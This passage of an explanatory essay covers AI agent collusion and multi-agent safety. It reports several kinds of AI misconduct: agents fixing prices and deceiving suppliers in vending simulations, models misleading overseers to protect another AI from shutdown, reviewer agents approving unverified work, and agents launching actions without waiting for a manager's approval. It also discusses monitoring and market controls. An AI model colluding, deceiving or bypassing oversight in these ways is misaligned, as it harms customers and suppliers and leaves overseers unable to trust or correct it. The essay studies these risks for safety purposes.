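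The Village team hasn't seen its agents abandon their goals to serve the collective, as many agents did on OpenAI's message board, though it hasn't analysed all its data. The team suggests that its agents don't become desperate over impossible goals, because nobody rewards or selects them for success. This fits the view that pressure to score helped cause the OpenAI incident, but the Village differs in other ways too. Its agents run on many models, have permission to talk, and can email the organisers for help.

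The organisers also do much to keep the Village going. They set new goals every few weeks, remind idle agents to work and step in when a project goes wrong. Agents without such help may not last as long. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* describes a simulation that the company Emergence AI created in May 2026. Ten agents lived in each of five virtual worlds, which had a currency and town meetings, and no humans intervened. Social order broke down in four of the five worlds. In one world, the agents turned to crime and died out within days.

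## When does stable cooperation among agents harm everyone else?

An arrangement can suit every agent in a group and still harm people outside it. Price-fixing is the simplest form of such collusion. The agents on OpenAI's message board shared their work freely, and much of the resulting harm fell on Hugging Face.

### How a cartel holds together

Suppose three agents resell drinks that they buy for $1.50 each, and 300 customers a day buy from whichever agent charges least. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 drinks and makes $65 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 300 and makes $192. If the others then drop their prices to $1.50 for good, nobody makes a profit after that. The undercutter gains $127 once and loses $65 on every later day, so the cartel can hold if the agents expect about two more days of trading.

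More generally, let n sellers share a joint profit of M per round. Keeping to the agreed price brings each seller M/n in every round, while undercutting brings almost M once and nothing afterwards. With a continuation probability of δ, keeping to the price is at least as good if

(M/n)·1/(1 − δ) ≥ M

which gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The argument is the same as for grim trigger in the public goods game, but the threshold behaves differently as the group grows.

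| Number of agents | δ needed to sustain contributions (r = 1.5) | δ needed to sustain a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

A defector in the public goods game gains at most the one unit it keeps, whereas a seller that undercuts a hundred-member cartel gives up its hundredth of the market and takes the whole market for one round.

In principle, a designer could keep δ high enough for useful work but too low for a cartel. With a δ of 0.7, eight agents could sustain contributions to a shared pool but not a cartel price. This may be difficult in practice. In the earlier example, occasional mistakes raised the δ that a hundred contributors needed from 0.66 to almost 0.99. Sellers that can change their prices every minute also expect many rounds, which raises their δ.

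Visible actions help cartels too. If rivals need k rounds to notice a price cut, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. For three sellers, a delay of five rounds raises the minimum δ from 0.67 to 0.92. A public price list removes this delay. Communication helps sellers settle on one of the many prices they could sustain.

A binding contract lets agents cooperate even if they never expect to deal with each other again. If an undercutter must pay the other two at least $127 in total, the three drink sellers can hold their price even when they sell for only one day. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but a program that enforces contracts automatically will enforce these too unless somebody builds in a check.

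### Language models as sellers

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment agreed on minimum prices within three rounds. In the first round, one agent used the sellers' private channel to warn that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on who would serve which niche.

The evidence is less clear for the agents without a channel, which only matched one another's prices. Competing sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price, but that price should be close to their cost, which was 10 here. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't say how far above 10 the prices were.

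Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has found cartels among several generations of models. In its Vending-Bench Arena, rival agents run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models.

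Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial return to the old behaviour. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 initiated every cartel but still finished behind both rivals. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

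Some of these cartels were unstable. In the run that produced the drink prices above, which Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke its truces 11 times in all, while GPT did so twice and Kimi once. Customers benefit when agents break these agreements, but training agents to keep their promises to one another could make cartels more durable.

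The most recent results look better, at least for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion among these three models in their Arena games, but there were only four games. All three models also deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

Collusion can also outlast the reward that encouraged it. In Cahyono (2026), *Sticky Collusion*, pairs of agents had to verify each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, and their reward favoured approval. Agents that had begun to approve unverified work often continued after learning that the reward had stopped. If a newcomer replaced one of them while the reward was still in place, collusion formed again, even when the newcomer ran on a different model. Wiping the agents' memories ended the collusion, as did repairing the fault that had led to it.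 After the repair, former colluders rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research on a similar problem in financial markets, where informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise.

### Models that protect other models

AI systems increasingly check one another's work, and people rely on those checks. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would carry out tasks that could lead to another AI's shutdown. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with the other AI but never asked it to protect that AI. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other AI against their instructions, for instance by giving misleading information. Rates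 of this behaviour reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other AI had been cooperative, but models also protected AIs they recognised as uncooperative.

Critics cited in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* argue that the setup may have shaped the result because the models might have recognised that they were in a simulation. Others think the models were imitating the protective behaviour of people in their training data. Potter replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and doesn't imply a motive.

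The replication *Peer Preservation in LLMs* supports both the finding and some of the doubts about it. It reproduced the overall pattern in five of the models, though rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. Models were no more protective of an AI than of a human employee who might be fired. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective.

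These results are evidence against a special loyalty among AIs, but a lenient reviewer is a problem whatever its motive. Having the same agents interact less often might not help, because the models weren't protecting the other AI in exchange for a favour. Hiding the other agent's history from the reviewer might reduce the leniency but probably wouldn't end it, since the models gave even uncooperative AIs some protection.

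### Good members, worse groups

Testing agents one at a time may not reveal how they behave together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In the game, each agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. An agent unsure whether its action would do good or harm has a reason to wait, because the person can veto a harmful action.

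In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm. If both campaigns run, the return is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both. If an agent waits, a manager decides for it. The manager knows the true returns but sometimes chooses badly. The table gives agent 1's expected payoffs.

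| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 scraps its campaign | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without asking | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait for the manager | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Scrap the campaign | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

Agent 1 prefers to wait if there is no campaign from agent 2, and vice versa, so each agent is corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 either waits or launches, agent 1 does better to launch, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign. Agent 2 then gets 0.10 by launching and 0.03 by waiting, so it launches too. This is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, and in it the manager doesn't get to decide on either campaign.

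This result depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available option, neither agent could expect to do better by launching without asking. Corrigibility also carries over to groups of any size when the effects of the agents' actions simply add up, because each agent's choice then doesn't change the value of the others' actions. But agents that think together are useful because their contributions depend on one another. Agrawal and colleagues analysed only pairs of agents that choose simultaneously and can't communicate.

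Communication might help in some cases. An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. As in the stag hunt, there are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both act. Waiting is the better choice for a system that thinks the chance of the other waiting is more than a third, so modest reassurance could be enough. Reassurance wouldn't be enough in the advertising example, because agent 1 gains by launching even if it is sure that agent 2 will wait.

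*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running the same language model on 12 business tasks. Ten of the tasks drew on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served the business goal better but did worse on ethics. When people rated the ethics of 74 proposals on a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations averaged 0.38 and the single agents averaged 0.72. Single agents refused more tasks, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap in the main ratings, which came from a language model.

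Shen and colleagues trace the gap partly to the division of labour. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting costs, tended to ignore ethical concerns that a single agent would have considered. Some agents objected, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Refusing to deal with a member is an easy way to punish free-riders, but here it silenced the objectors. Agents that reviewed colleagues' code often approved it without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

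With a better model, Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a task about treating hospital patients. In a task about recommending news articles, both behaved better than before, but the gap stayed the same. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap, so organising agents doesn't always create one, and developers have to test the organisation itself to find out whether it does.

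### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose controlling these risks through the market in which agents deal with one another. Their design has four layers: market rules, safety standards for individual agents, monitoring, and outside regulation. If each layer misses one violation in ten and their failures are independent, one in 10,000 gets past all four. If the layers all miss the same violations, one in ten gets through. This could happen if the monitoring agents run on the same model as the traders.

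One rule would charge agents for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent would pay more to add data to a shared database if the data were already there, because duplicates slow everyone's searches. But repetition can also catch errors. The fee would penalise taking the third bearing on Hutchins's ship, which is valuable because it should agree with the first two. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that setting the fee would require estimating what information is worth for each problem.

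Agents would also deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. If the overseer catches one violation in ten, the bond must be at least ten times what the agent could gain. A drink seller that could gain $6,500 from a cartel ($65 a day for 100 days) would have to deposit $65,000. Small operators might not be able to afford that, which would leave fewer sellers and make collusion easier. If bonds reduced a market from eight sellers to three, the δ needed for a cartel would fall from 0.88 to 0.67.

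Each agent would have a permanent identifier linked to its legal owner, and a tamper-proof ledger would record its actions. These records support the reputations that useful cooperation depends on, but a cartel could also use them to identify members that undercut it. Showing the ledger to overseers immediately and to competitors only after a delay would make it harder for the cartel to punish those members, but the delay would also leave honest agents with outdated information about potential partners.

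Overseers could search the ledger for suspicious patterns, such as trades that go in a circle. Suppose 20 of 1,000 groups of sellers collude, and a program flags 90% of the colluding groups and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 18 colluding groups and 49 honest ones, so most automatic penalties would fall on honest groups.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep the market separate from the internet and the financial system, and to have people approve actions that affect the outside world. They point out that agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and that every channel for doing so can also let harm through. A busy market could produce far more approval requests than people can review. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, and so lose business to less careful ones. Safety certificates could offset this by letting safer agents charge more, though the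 risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

### Tests, mixed models and limits on communication

Tests of cooperation should count harm to outsiders. The drinks cartel would pass a test that added up only the agents' profits, because its members make $195 a day between them instead of nothing. But their customers pay $195 more, so the total gain is zero, or less if some people go without a drink. Testers also have to know who might be affected, since a test that counted only harm to customers would have missed the deception of suppliers in the latest Arena games. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and results for one group may not apply to a larger one.

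Using different models could make tacit agreement less likely. Suppose each agent accepts 70% of proposals to form a cartel. Three copies of one model that always answer alike will form a cartel 70% of the time, but three agents that decide independently will all accept only 34% of the time. GPT-5.5's refusals show that one unwilling model can keep a cartel from covering the whole market. But models made by two other companies agreed to Sol's price floor, and Cahyono's colluders could draw in a partner that ran on a different model. Using different models can also make useful agreements harder to reach, since the same calculation applies to any proposal that needs everyone's consent.

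Limiting which agents can communicate has similar drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing the market into sections and routing messages between them through a monitored gateway. Closing the private channel in Anthropic's experiment ended the explicit agreements, but the agents still matched prices. Blocking communication also stops agents from pooling evidence or warning one another about mistakes. To prevent problems such as the flooded job queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules. A forum that overseers can read might keep more of these benefits than a ban would, though sellers could still coordinate through their public prices.

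Cartel law covers some of the remaining cases. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that US enforcers apply existing law to pricing algorithms, and that the case against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, is leading to settlements with landlords. But US law generally requires proof of an agreement, so sellers that only follow one another's public prices are harder to prosecute.

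The law also has to distinguish harmful agreements from useful ones. Four subscribers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models (Levine, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law can accommodate such an agreement if its purpose is safety.
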